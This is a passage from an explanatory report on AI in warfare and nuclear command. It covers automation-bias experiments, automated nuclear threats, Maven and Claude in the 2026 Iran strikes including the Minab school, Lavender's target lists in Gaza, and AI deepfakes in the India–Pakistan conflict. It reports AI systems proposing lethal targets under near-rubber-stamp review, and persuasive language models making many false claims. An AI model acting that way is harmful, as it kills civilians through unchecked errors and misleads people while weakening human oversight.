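The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This rejection rate is probably much too high. The 702 civilians played 3,510 easier rounds, and an AI advised them in about 45 per cent of these, or roughly 1,580. The analysis covers 1,592 rounds, about the same number, so it seems to include rounds in which the participant's first answer already matched the advice and keeping it was not a rejection.

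Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than from the AI system, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when participants saw more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), though he warns against relying on a single study. According to a reader's summary posted under Bruce Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

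The explanations that removed the aversion could do harm in other settings. Detail makes people more willing to act on a machine's recommendation, which helps only if the recommendation is good. If a warning system gave a detailed, convincing account of an attack that wasn't happening, people might find it harder to doubt than a bare alarm.

In an Australian experiment reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached or walked past friendly troops. The cadets aimed a remote weapon with a mouse and decided whether to fire. Some clips had labels like those an AI would add, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly changed how often cadets made the right decision. In one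 set of clips, cadets were much more likely to make the wrong decision when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle, and the labels did not fix this.

Dobos and colleagues had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may be why the cadets ignored them. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. The cadets could see the stranger for themselves, whereas an officer facing a missile alarm cannot see the missile and has to choose between instruments, some of which may share the same software.

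There is less evidence about more senior officers. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical AI systems for strategic decisions, with varying features (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). The officers put more trust in systems that were precise, had non-lethal purposes and left humans some control. International oversight also increased their trust, so rules need not make officers less willing to use AI. But the survey measured attitudes, and an officer who says that human control matters might still accept a machine's advice when tired or under pressure.

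### From a survey to a command post

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a series of experiments in which AI advice made people less likely to withhold judgement, even when the advice was wrong. In one experiment with 853 participants, who received the advice whether they wanted it or not, offering money for accuracy made them more likely to override it, but they still withheld judgement less often than people who had no AI advice. Money is a poor substitute for real stakes, since nobody dies if a survey participant makes a mistake. The finding matters for nuclear warning because "I don't know" may be the best answer an officer can give while waiting for data from another sensor.

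Real stakes could also make people rely more on machines. Participants in these experiments had only money at stake, while a Patriot crew that waits too long risks being killed. Fear and exhaustion might make an officer follow advice that a rested volunteer would question.

The advice in the experiments was also wrong far more often than a good military system's would be. In the aircraft test, it was wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. A warning officer might work with a system for years without seeing it fail, so these experiments may underestimate how much that officer would trust it.

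Participants in the aircraft test always had to answer before hearing the advice, so they also could not make errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Requiring people to answer first could be a useful safeguard, since it makes them form their own view, but a crew may not have time for it.

Missile warnings go to teams. If three officers each had an 8 per cent chance of accepting a false alarm and judged it independently, all three would accept it about once in 2,000 times. But real officers look at the same displays and talk to each other, so their judgments are not independent. If a general accepts the alarm and the others defer, three people may offer no more protection than one. Kahn and colleagues note that procedures could cause the same mistakes, even in a crew with no automation bias, if they require officers to trust an algorithm more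 than its accuracy deserves. Testing these effects would take experiments with whole crews using their actual checklists.

### Throwing away the steering wheel

All of this assumes that a government wants someone to be able to stop a launch. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied nuclear strategy, explained why it might not. In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Nuclear threats are similarly hard to make credible. A leader who carries one out against another nuclear state invites destruction in return, so an enemy may reasonably expect the leader to back down. Schelling's answer was a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a leader deliberately creates a risk of war that neither side fully controls.

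A machine could take this further, since it wouldn't take retaliation into account unless someone programmed it to. Schelling imagined a "little black box" that would respond automatically. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, explains that the more automatic the response, the less reason an enemy has to test whether the leader would carry out the threat.

A threat to launch nuclear weapons automatically can work even when the other side thinks it is probably a bluff. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a defending country will resist an invasion unless it thinks the chance of a nuclear attack is above 10 per cent. If the invader's leader has to order the attack, the defender puts the chance at 2 per cent and resists. The invader then announces that a computer will launch automatically if the defender resists. Even if the defender sees only a 1 in 5 chance that the system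 exists and is switched on, the chance of attack rises to about 22 per cent, and the defender backs down.

The trick depends on the other driver seeing the wheel fly out in time. It also fails if both drivers throw theirs away.

### Automated threats put to the British

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested how members of the British public and Members of Parliament respond to automated nuclear threats. In their scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia in 2030, and Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version Putin controls the launch, while in the other Russia's AI will launch automatically when its warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin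 has given the order.

The table shows how the automated threat changed people's answers compared with the threat under Putin's control.

| Sample | Belief that Russia would strike if NATO defied the threat | Support for defying the threat | Belief that Russia might launch by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Up 12 points | Down | Up 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Up | No significant change | Up |
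| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant change | Down 9 points | No significant change |

In the 2023 survey, which stated that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, the share of people strongly opposed to defying Putin rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that statement in 2024 because a real system might have an override. Without it, support for defying Putin no longer changed significantly.

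The theory is that people back down because they find an automated threat more believable. Only the 2023 survey clearly supports both parts of this theory. MPs were less willing to defy Putin when a computer was in charge, but they put the chance of a Russian strike at about 39 per cent in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs felt less certain of their estimate in the computer version, or that automation gave them a better excuse for backing down. Unlike the public, each MP also read both versions, so some may have guessed what the study was about.

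Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the fear of accidents could help the invader by making the other side more anxious to end the crisis. But for a threat to work, those who obey it must also expect to be safer. In the 2023 survey, automation raised the perceived risk of an attack by about the same amount whether or not NATO obeyed. Backing down would therefore have reduced that risk by hardly any more than it would have without automation, unless people expected Russia to switch the system off afterwards.

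### Why a state might still want one

If automation makes threats even slightly more effective, a government that is losing a conventional war may be tempted by it. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that governments that fear a strike on their leaders may be tempted too. They also think an automated threat would be more believable from an autocrat known to distrust the army. They cite Pakistan's attempt at nuclear blackmail in the Kargil War of 1999, when it sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir. Pakistan still has weaker conventional forces than India and very little warning time, so it has some of the motives they describe, but that is not evidence that it plans such a system. In the United States, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the country needed an automated system to guarantee retaliation. A reply in War on the Rocks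 called the idea "a recipe for disaster".

The advantage looks small compared with the risk. Schwartz and Horowitz call effects of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest", and many people were still willing to defend Estonia. In the scenario, intelligence agencies also confirmed that the system was on. A real threat would be harder to verify, because a state would be very unlikely to show an enemy its code and has strong reason to bluff.

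The risk of an accident would continue as long as the system was on. At the hypothetical crisis rate used earlier, one false alarm in 1,000 days, a system that launched on every alarm would have a 3 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake in a month. Hackers could increase that risk. Schwartz and Horowitz advise NATO countries never to build such a system and expect most leaders to refuse. Soviet officials built Perimeter because they feared a strike on their leadership, but even they kept officers in it.

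## AI in recent wars and in nuclear command systems

Armed forces already use AI to help choose targets in war. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They planned many of these strikes with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) explains in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* There is no public evidence that the targeting software used in Iran, Gaza or Ukraine has a role in nuclear command, but these wars show how such software and the people using it perform when mistakes can kill people.

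### From sensor data to a list of targets

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Palantir, an American data company, now builds the main software. By 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding 179 sources of data into it.

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
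|---|---|---|
| Collect | Puts drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents on one map | Directs sensors and adds documents |
| Detect | Draws a yellow box around each possible target in an image | Confirms or corrects the label |
| Interpret | Uses a language model to find patterns across thousands of detections | Asks questions and judges the answers |
| Match | Ranks available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | Chooses the target and the weapon |
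| Strike | Shows the result through the sensors | Orders the strike and checks the damage |

The language model has been Anthropic's Claude, though the company and the Pentagon have since fallen out over how the military may use it.

There is a human in the loop because a person can stop the process when an object is labelled, when a target is chosen or when a strike is ordered. But an analyst who confirms that a yellow box on the screen contains a lorry has not established whose lorry it is, and the officer choosing a weapon may assume that someone else has. Many other targets, such as bases and headquarters, come from military databases where entries stay for years, and planners work from whatever those records contain.

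Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalls that analysts used to spend about 3 per cent of their time on analysis and the rest gathering data. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven performed as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Figures on mistakes are scarcer and older. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 that put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved a good deal since. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but its evidence covers speed and staffing, not error rates.

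Even if every label were correct, people would still be short of time. If 20 people each worked a 12-hour shift, they would have 240 hours for 1,000 targets, or about 14 minutes per target for everything from checking the images to choosing the weapon. The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed the Iranian targets, so the real figure could be very different.

### The air war against Iran

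Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the military used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, Breaking Defense reported. That is an average of about 340 a day. After three weeks, the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Senior officials also said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped to choose the weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

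They have not said how many of the 13,000 targets the software proposed, how many proposals people rejected or how often it was wrong. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on the software's performance. The more specific claims come from anonymous sources, who told the Washington Post that Maven and Claude suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes the Post's passage and contrasts it with the official fact sheets, which did not list Maven.

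CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. It is hard to know how much of that increase came from software, because planners had probably prepared many of the opening targets well in advance, and faster targeting is of little use without enough aircraft and missiles. American forces fired about 900 missiles in the first 12 hours, according to a Washington Post report cited by India TV (2026).

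Those opening strikes reportedly hit the compound of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and killed him. Other governments may now worry more about losing their leaders in the first hours of a war, the fear that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the strikes are poor evidence that anyone would try to kill the leaders of a nuclear state.

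### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to KEYT, an American television station. UN investigators found that this strike and another in the town of Lamerd killed at least 178 civilians, 22 of them in Lamerd, which implies at least 156 deaths at the school.

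In September the investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to hold the United States responsible for both strikes and to consider them war crimes. They found that American forces had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the school and failed to verify it adequately, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that they also found the school was the intended point of impact, not a stray hit from an attack on the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound. The White House rejected the findings, and Central Command denies carrying out the Lamerd strike.

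The Pentagon's own inquiry reached Central Command in April. Members of Congress demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but the Pentagon had not published it by September.

Press accounts give more weight to an old record that identified the building as part of a naval base. Both explanations could be true if planners had the outdated record and a report that a commander was inside. The military also missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people working from outdated information. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare them with older pictures had little reason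 to doubt the record. The internal American report also attributes the mistake to human error, not technology, according to the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog.

AI could have contributed without creating the faulty record. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI carried bad intelligence into decisions at unprecedented speed and left fewer chances to verify it. That inference is reasonable, but no public record shows whether Maven proposed the school as a target or how long anyone spent reviewing it.

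Other explanations don't involve AI. American forces killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 and ten Afghan civilians in a mistaken strike in 2021, according to Lawfare. In 2025, the Pentagon had also ended a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Allam's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026) cites current and former officials who said that keeping the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year.

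Too little automation may have been part of the problem. Software is good at comparing new satellite pictures with old ones, and some targeting experts want an automatic check against services such as Google Maps to flag anomalies for a person to review. An AI system can catch such errors only if someone gives it current data and asks it to look for contradictions.

### Lists of people in Gaza

The Israeli system Lavender proposed people as targets. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Yuval Abraham for *'Lavender'*, a 2024 investigation in +972 Magazine, that the system scored Gaza's residents by how closely their data resembled those of known militants, and at one stage marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. Early in the war, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. They knew from a sample that the system was wrong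 about 10 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were marked by mistake, and checking the target's sex would have caught few of these errors.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts examine each target independently. Abraham's sources had first-hand knowledge, but they are anonymous, and outsiders have not been able to check their account against the software or the strike records. The pace of targeting is less disputed. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that AI had raised the production of targets in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day.

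RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* observes that commentators were quick to compare Maven with the Israeli systems. But according to CSIS, Maven mostly labels objects and places. An analyst can check whether something is a launcher by looking at the picture, but a score for militancy is much harder to check. If the officers' account is right, the 20-second reviews strongly support the experts in Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* who think that human oversight is becoming a rubber stamp. No comparable review time is public for Iran.

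### Drones that find their own targets

In Ukraine, both sides have reason to make drones more autonomous, because jamming cuts the link between drone and pilot. To get around this, the pilot usually selects a target on a screen and lets software steer the final approach. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon in the strict sense, because a person has chosen what it attacks.

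Ukraine's security service said that pilots flew the drones in the June 2025 raid on Russia's strategic bombers, and that when some drones lost their signal, software took over and followed a planned route to a designated target.

There is less evidence of drones that search for targets by themselves. Ukraine's military intelligence agency says a Russian drone, the V2U, can do this. The agency had access to captured drones, which can show what the software can do but not how often Russian units let it choose targets. UN experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that could attack without a link to an operator. The experts did not establish that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone in that mode.

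Camouflage is one reason to keep a person involved in targeting. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Livingstone for *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because the enemy hides them. The Ukrainian companies interviewed for the article said they leave the final decision to a human, but soldiers under fire may use their products differently.

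### What is known about AI in nuclear command

The United States has published the most about its plans. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He said a human would stay in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, reads this as a sign of growing momentum. But Cotton also said the command needed more data scientists and spoke of opportunities to bring AI into nuclear systems, so at least some of this was still only planned. A few months earlier, Congress had adopted a policy statement that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for positive human action to carry out the president's order.

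These commitments leave room for AI in warning and planning. Chris McGuire, a former American official who proposed the human-control pledge in 2021, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that reading the pledge as a ban on AI in NC3 is "profoundly wrong". He expects AI throughout the system, with great benefits for early warning, as long as the president makes the initial decision.

Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, raises a harder case in the same conversation. A president might approve one overall plan to destroy China's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region would then find and hit their targets without further approval. A human would have made only the original decision. Vaddi says no American nuclear delivery system has such autonomy now, and imagines the question arising in perhaps 30 years.

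AI used in conventional targeting could become more closely linked to nuclear command before then. CSIS lists no nuclear role for Maven, but the Pentagon has made the software a core part of its effort to connect sensors and forces across all the services. Hays writes that the modernisation of nuclear command has to align with this effort. In April 2025 congressional auditors found that the effort still lacked a guiding framework. If the conventional and nuclear networks become more closely linked, a mistaken assessment could pass from one to the other, as Shanahan fears.

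Less is publicly known about Russia. It has Perimeter and is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can carry a nuclear warhead. McGuire says American officials worry about accidental use of Poseidon. Poseidon has no crew, but it does not necessarily choose when or what to attack, and Russia has not published how it would control the weapon after launch. There is no good public evidence of whether Russia has added machine learning to Perimeter or to its early-warning system.

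Chinese military doctrine promotes "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI supports everything from reconnaissance to command. China is also building the satellites and radars that would make AI useful for missile warning, but neither fact is evidence that it uses AI in nuclear decisions. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though Vaddi calls this a shared intent rather than an agreement. Their statement is also narrower than the American pledge, which covers actions that inform the decision. Vaddi says that how each country is integrating AI into its armed forces is a well-kept secret.

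### The security of command networks

The United States is replacing analogue equipment in its nuclear command system with digital equipment. Hays expects this to make communications faster and more resilient, but also to introduce new weaknesses in software, radio links and supply chains.

AI can search software for flaws, which helps both attackers and defenders. Even if defenders find a flaw first, they may be slow to fix it, because changes to a system that must work in a nuclear war need careful testing. Responsibility for the American modernisation is also split among several organisations, which Hays thinks makes the work harder to coordinate.

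CSIS suggests that AI agents that write and test code could improve Maven's security. Neither the government nor its contractors have said whether they use AI this way.

### From conventional targets to nuclear decisions

The lessons of these wars apply most directly to peacetime nuclear planning. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has produced computer-vision models for Maven, and much American nuclear targeting uses the agency's images. At Minab, an outdated record apparently survived on a target list, and an official told KEYT that the failures went back years. The same could happen with a nuclear target list. Nuclear planners have more time to find such a mistake, but they carry out no strikes that would reveal it.

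Missile-warning software is harder to test against real events than targeting software. An army that hits 340 targets a day can find out within weeks how often its software is wrong, if it investigates and admits its mistakes, but early-warning officers may go their whole careers without seeing a real attack. Even an excellent record in Iran would therefore be little evidence of how well an AI system could recognise a missile attack.

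Speed also matters more in a conventional war, where a launcher may move before a slow army can hit it. A government with a second-strike force gains much less from acting quickly. Officers who have spent a war approving a machine's proposals might still carry that habit into a nuclear post, or they might be more suspicious of such proposals after Minab. Nobody has published a study of either possibility.

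The targeting officers in these wars already had orders to attack and were choosing targets, whereas a president facing a missile alarm would have to decide whether to attack at all, knowing that the decision could kill millions of people on both sides.

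## False information in wars between religious and nuclear rivals

A falsehood about an enemy can lead a government to misread a missile alarm. The best case for studying this danger is the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, which involved religion from the start. During the fighting, people filled social media with AI-generated images, old war footage and scenes from video games.

### Four days in May

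On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist spot in Indian-administered Kashmir. Survivors said the gunmen had picked out Hindu men. India accused Pakistan of involvement, which Pakistan denied. India also suspended the two countries' treaty on sharing the Indus rivers. Pakistan said it would treat any attempt to divert the water as an act of war.

The political scientist Christopher Clary reconstructs the fighting between India and Pakistan in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). On 7 May India struck nine sites that it linked to terrorism. Two were deep in Pakistani Punjab, which India had not attacked since the 1971 war. Pakistan shot down perhaps as many as four Indian aircraft within hours. Both sides then sent drones, and on the night of 9 May India hit about eleven military sites, including an air base near the Pakistani capital. Pakistan fired conventionally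 armed ballistic missiles at India for the first time. American officials pressed both governments to stop, and the two armies agreed to a ceasefire by hotline on the afternoon of 10 May, by which time fewer than 200 people had died.

Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, and three hours later the defence minister said no meeting was planned. Otherwise there was less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises between India and Pakistan.

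Some of the most consequential falsehoods came from officials and did not involve AI. Pakistan's military denied its drone attacks until the last night of the conflict, so the Pakistani public saw India's retaliation on the morning of 8 May as new aggression. Clary reports that some of Pakistan's elite complained in private that their government should already have hit back.

At about 1.45 a.m. on 10 May, Pakistan's chief military spokesman claimed that India had fired six missiles that landed in India, five of them in Amritsar, Sikhism's holiest city. Clary found no evidence for this. He suggests that Pakistan wanted a pretext for its own missile attack or had misread signs of an Indian one. According to *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, people on TikTok used similar claims about India bombing its own state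 of Punjab to incite Sikhs.

### A forged confession

On 8 May Indian accounts shared a video in which the same spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to regret the loss of two Pakistani fighter jets. The footage came from a real press conference on 27 December 2024. Someone had cloned the general's voice with AI and altered his lip movements to match.

The channel News18 Bangla broadcast part of the clip that day, and the Times of India reported that Pakistan had admitted the losses. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News found the original with a reverse image search and confirmed the match by checking that the journalists in both videos sat in the same order and wore the same clothes. The Times of India rewrote its article, and two other newspapers removed theirs. Dawn reported that Pakistani state television had rejected the video, but few Indians were likely to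 believe the channel during a war. *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* (Chatterjee), an independent check published at 1.15 p.m. on 9 May, quoted Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, who confirmed that the voice was AI-generated. By then the video had been online for between 13 and 37 hours, in a conflict that lasted about 88 hours.

In August a Pakistani propaganda account posted a deepfake in which the head of India's air force admitted losing six jets and a drone. According to The Week's *Did India lose 6 jets and a Heron UAV during Operation Sindoor?* (2025), the Indian government's fact-checkers identified it as AI-made. During the conflict India had refused to say whether it had lost any aircraft, although it almost certainly had, and a fake admission is easier to believe when people already suspect losses.

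### The radiation leak that never happened

The rumour of a nuclear accident began after India bombed the air base at Sargodha. Social media users claimed that India had also hit the nearby Kirana Hills, where Pakistan allegedly stores nuclear weapons. Television channels discussed the claim, and the Indian air force denied it on 12 May.

Around midnight that night, several large accounts posted nearly identical reports of a medical emergency in Pakistan, with hospital photographs from the Covid pandemic. In *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, a report for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate in Washington, Khan, Raj and Khan (2025) take this as a sign of coordination. On 13 May a letter headed "Radiological Safety Bulletin" appeared, supposedly from the Pakistani government, confirming a leak. Verified accounts shared it, and the right-wing site OpIndia ran an article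 about the speculation, as Alt News documented.

The letter claiming a radiation leak in Pakistan was a crude forgery, and someone could have produced the whole story with old photographs and a word processor. Alphonso (2025), in *Fake Letter Claims Radiation Leak In Pakistan*, pointed out the letter's spelling mistakes and inconsistent formatting the same day. Pakistan's climate ministry then disowned it, according to the Digital Rights Foundation's *Viral claims of radiation leak in Pakistan are false*. PTI's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan IAEA* (2025) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency ruled out a leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility on 15 May.

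The letter appeared three days into the ceasefire. The rumour would have been more dangerous during the fighting, because an attack on stored warheads might be the start of a disarming strike. Even then, Pakistan's commanders could have telephoned the site to check. Indians were easier to fool, and those who came to believe that their air force had bombed Pakistan's nuclear weapons without consequences might demand similar strikes in the next crisis.

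### Old footage, video games and AI

Khan, Raj and Khan collected 1,200 misleading posts from both countries. Recycling pictures and video was the most common technique on each side. The table gives some of their examples.

| What people thought they saw | What it was | How far it spread |
|---|---|---|
| The Rawalpindi stadium in ruins | An AI-generated image | 9.6 million views for one post |
| Pakistani jets shot down over India | A flight simulator | 2.2 million views for one post |
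| Indian bombing of Pakistan | Footage of Gaza | 727,000 views for one post, and national news outlets |
| An Indian naval attack on Karachi | A photograph of a 2023 naval drill | At least five news outlets and an Indian cabinet minister |
| An Indian drone strike on a mosque in Islamabad | An unrelated fire | Several coordinated accounts |

Recycled footage is fairly easy to expose. EBU's *Gaza strikes and video game clips falsely shared as 'Operation Sindoor'* used a reverse image search to match a video said to show an Indian strike on Bahawalpur to an October 2023 post about Gaza. This method doesn't work on a wholly AI-generated picture, which has no older original. Few corrections reached the people who had seen the falsehoods. Of 437 posts that Khan, Raj and Khan examined on X, only 73 carried a Community Note, a correction written by other users.

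Some people spread falsehoods on purpose and said so. The Jaipur Dialogues, an Indian account with more than 460,000 followers, told its followers, "If the news damages Pakistan — true or false — amplify it." Corrections did not matter to users who wanted to help their side.

Religion gave many of these posts their emotional force. Khan, Khan and colleagues gathered about 1,100 posts, most of them from Indian accounts. Pakistani posts presented the war as a battle against infidels and compared it to the Battle of Badr, an early Muslim victory. Indian posts insulted Islam and called Indian Muslims agents of Pakistan. Such falsehoods could hurt people without any AI. After Mohammad Iqbal, a seminary teacher, was killed by shelling on the Indian side of Kashmir, Indian news channels called him a Pakistani terrorist until the local police corrected them.

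### A minister and a fake threat

The clearest case of a falsehood reaching someone senior in a nuclear state happened in 2016, before AI could produce convincing fakes. The website AWD News falsely reported that Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan "with a nuclear attack" if it sent troops to Syria. It attributed the threat to Moshe Yaalon, who had already left office.

On 23 December Khawaja Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, replied on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too", in the text preserved by NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks. The Israeli defence ministry answered the next day that the threat "was never said", according to TRT World's *Pakistani defence minister falls victim to fake news*. Asif later deleted the tweet.

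In 2018 an analyst at the security company FireEye linked AWD News to an Iranian influence operation, according to The Express Tribune's *Iranian fake news website provoked Khawaja Asif to threaten Israel*. If that is right, a short article in bad English by Iranian propagandists led one nuclear state to threaten another.

Israel and Pakistan share no border and were not in a crisis, so they had time to clear up the mistake. Asif was defence minister again in May 2025, and he denied that the nuclear command body was meeting. A forged Indian threat on the night of 9 May would have reached the same minister when real missiles made it plausible.

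### Israel, Iran and the growth of AI fakes

In June 2025 Israel and Iran fought for twelve days. Fact-checkers at EDMO, the European Digital Media Observatory, looked for the usual fakes after Israel's first strikes and, to their surprise, found none, because so many people were posting real pictures. Some users dismissed a genuine photograph of a body in Tehran as fake. AI-made videos appeared once Iran retaliated. One AI image of dozens of missiles falling on Tel Aviv had 27 million views, according to the BBC's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation*.

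A study reported by The Jerusalem Post found that AI had produced about a fifth of the fake content in the conflict between Israel and Iran. Nine-tenths of the AI-made items favored Iran, often by inventing successes such as a downed Israeli F-35. Pro-Israeli accounts also used AI. Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025) describes an AI-enabled influence operation that timed its posts to the Israeli air strikes on Tehran's Evin Prison and promoted the overthrow of Iran's government.

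Much more AI material appeared during the war that began in February 2026. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* quotes Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, who thought within days that the war might already have set a record for viral AI fakes in a conflict. His colleague Thomas Copeland found that AI videos and fake satellite images had been viewed hundreds of millions of times and that some creators were making money from them. Profit can therefore lead people to make fakes about a war even if they don't care who wins.

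*AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation* (Atkinson, 2026) identified an image of wrapped bodies after a strike on an Iranian school as AI-generated because it contained duplicated details. The image was fake, but a strike had killed children at the school in Minab. A fake picture of a real atrocity can inflame people who believe it and give others an excuse to dismiss the deaths.

### AI-made hatred between religious communities

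The most detailed evidence on religious incitement comes from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* (2025). Its researchers chose 297 public accounts with large followings on X, Facebook and Instagram that regularly posted extreme right-wing content in Hindi or English. They found 1,326 AI-made images and videos attacking Muslims, posted between May 2023 and May 2025. Few appeared before mid-2024 and many afterwards, as image generators became easier to use.

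The pictures showed Muslims as snakes in skullcaps. They also sexualised Muslim women and illustrated conspiracy theories such as "Rail Jihad", the claim that Muslims were sabotaging trains. Some turned scenes of violence into cute cartoons in the style of the Japanese film studio Ghibli. The researchers reported 187 posts for breaking the platforms' rules, and at the time of writing only one had been removed.

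The researchers picked accounts they already knew to be hateful, so these numbers don't measure how common such images are in India. Most of the reported 27.3 million "engagements" were views. The posts received about 2.8 million likes, comments and shares, or roughly 2,100 each. The researchers warn of physical violence but did not test whether any image led to an attack.

After a teenager killed three girls in Southport, England, in 2024, people used AI images to stoke anti-Muslim anger, and riots followed in several towns. But the most important falsehood was a made-up identity for the attacker, which took only a line of text to spread.

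There is better evidence that online hatred in general can lead to violence. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2021) found that when hostility to refugees rose on German Facebook pages, attacks on refugees rose more in places where more people used Facebook. The link weakened during Facebook or internet outages, which suggests that the posts partly caused the attacks. Nobody has done a comparable study of AI-made images in India or Pakistan.

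### How well AI persuades

Experiments are needed to find out whether people changed their minds, because view counts don't show this. The largest is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The statements covered 707 political issues.

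The most persuasive combination of training and instructions moved opinions by about 16 points compared with a control group, and by about 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Conversations with GPT-4o were about 40 per cent more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. More than a third of the effect remained after a month. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added very little, although many people had feared it would make AI especially persuasive.

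The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the settings that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. About 30 per cent of the most persuasive version's factual claims were wrong. A government that cared only about winning an argument would have little reason to correct these errors.

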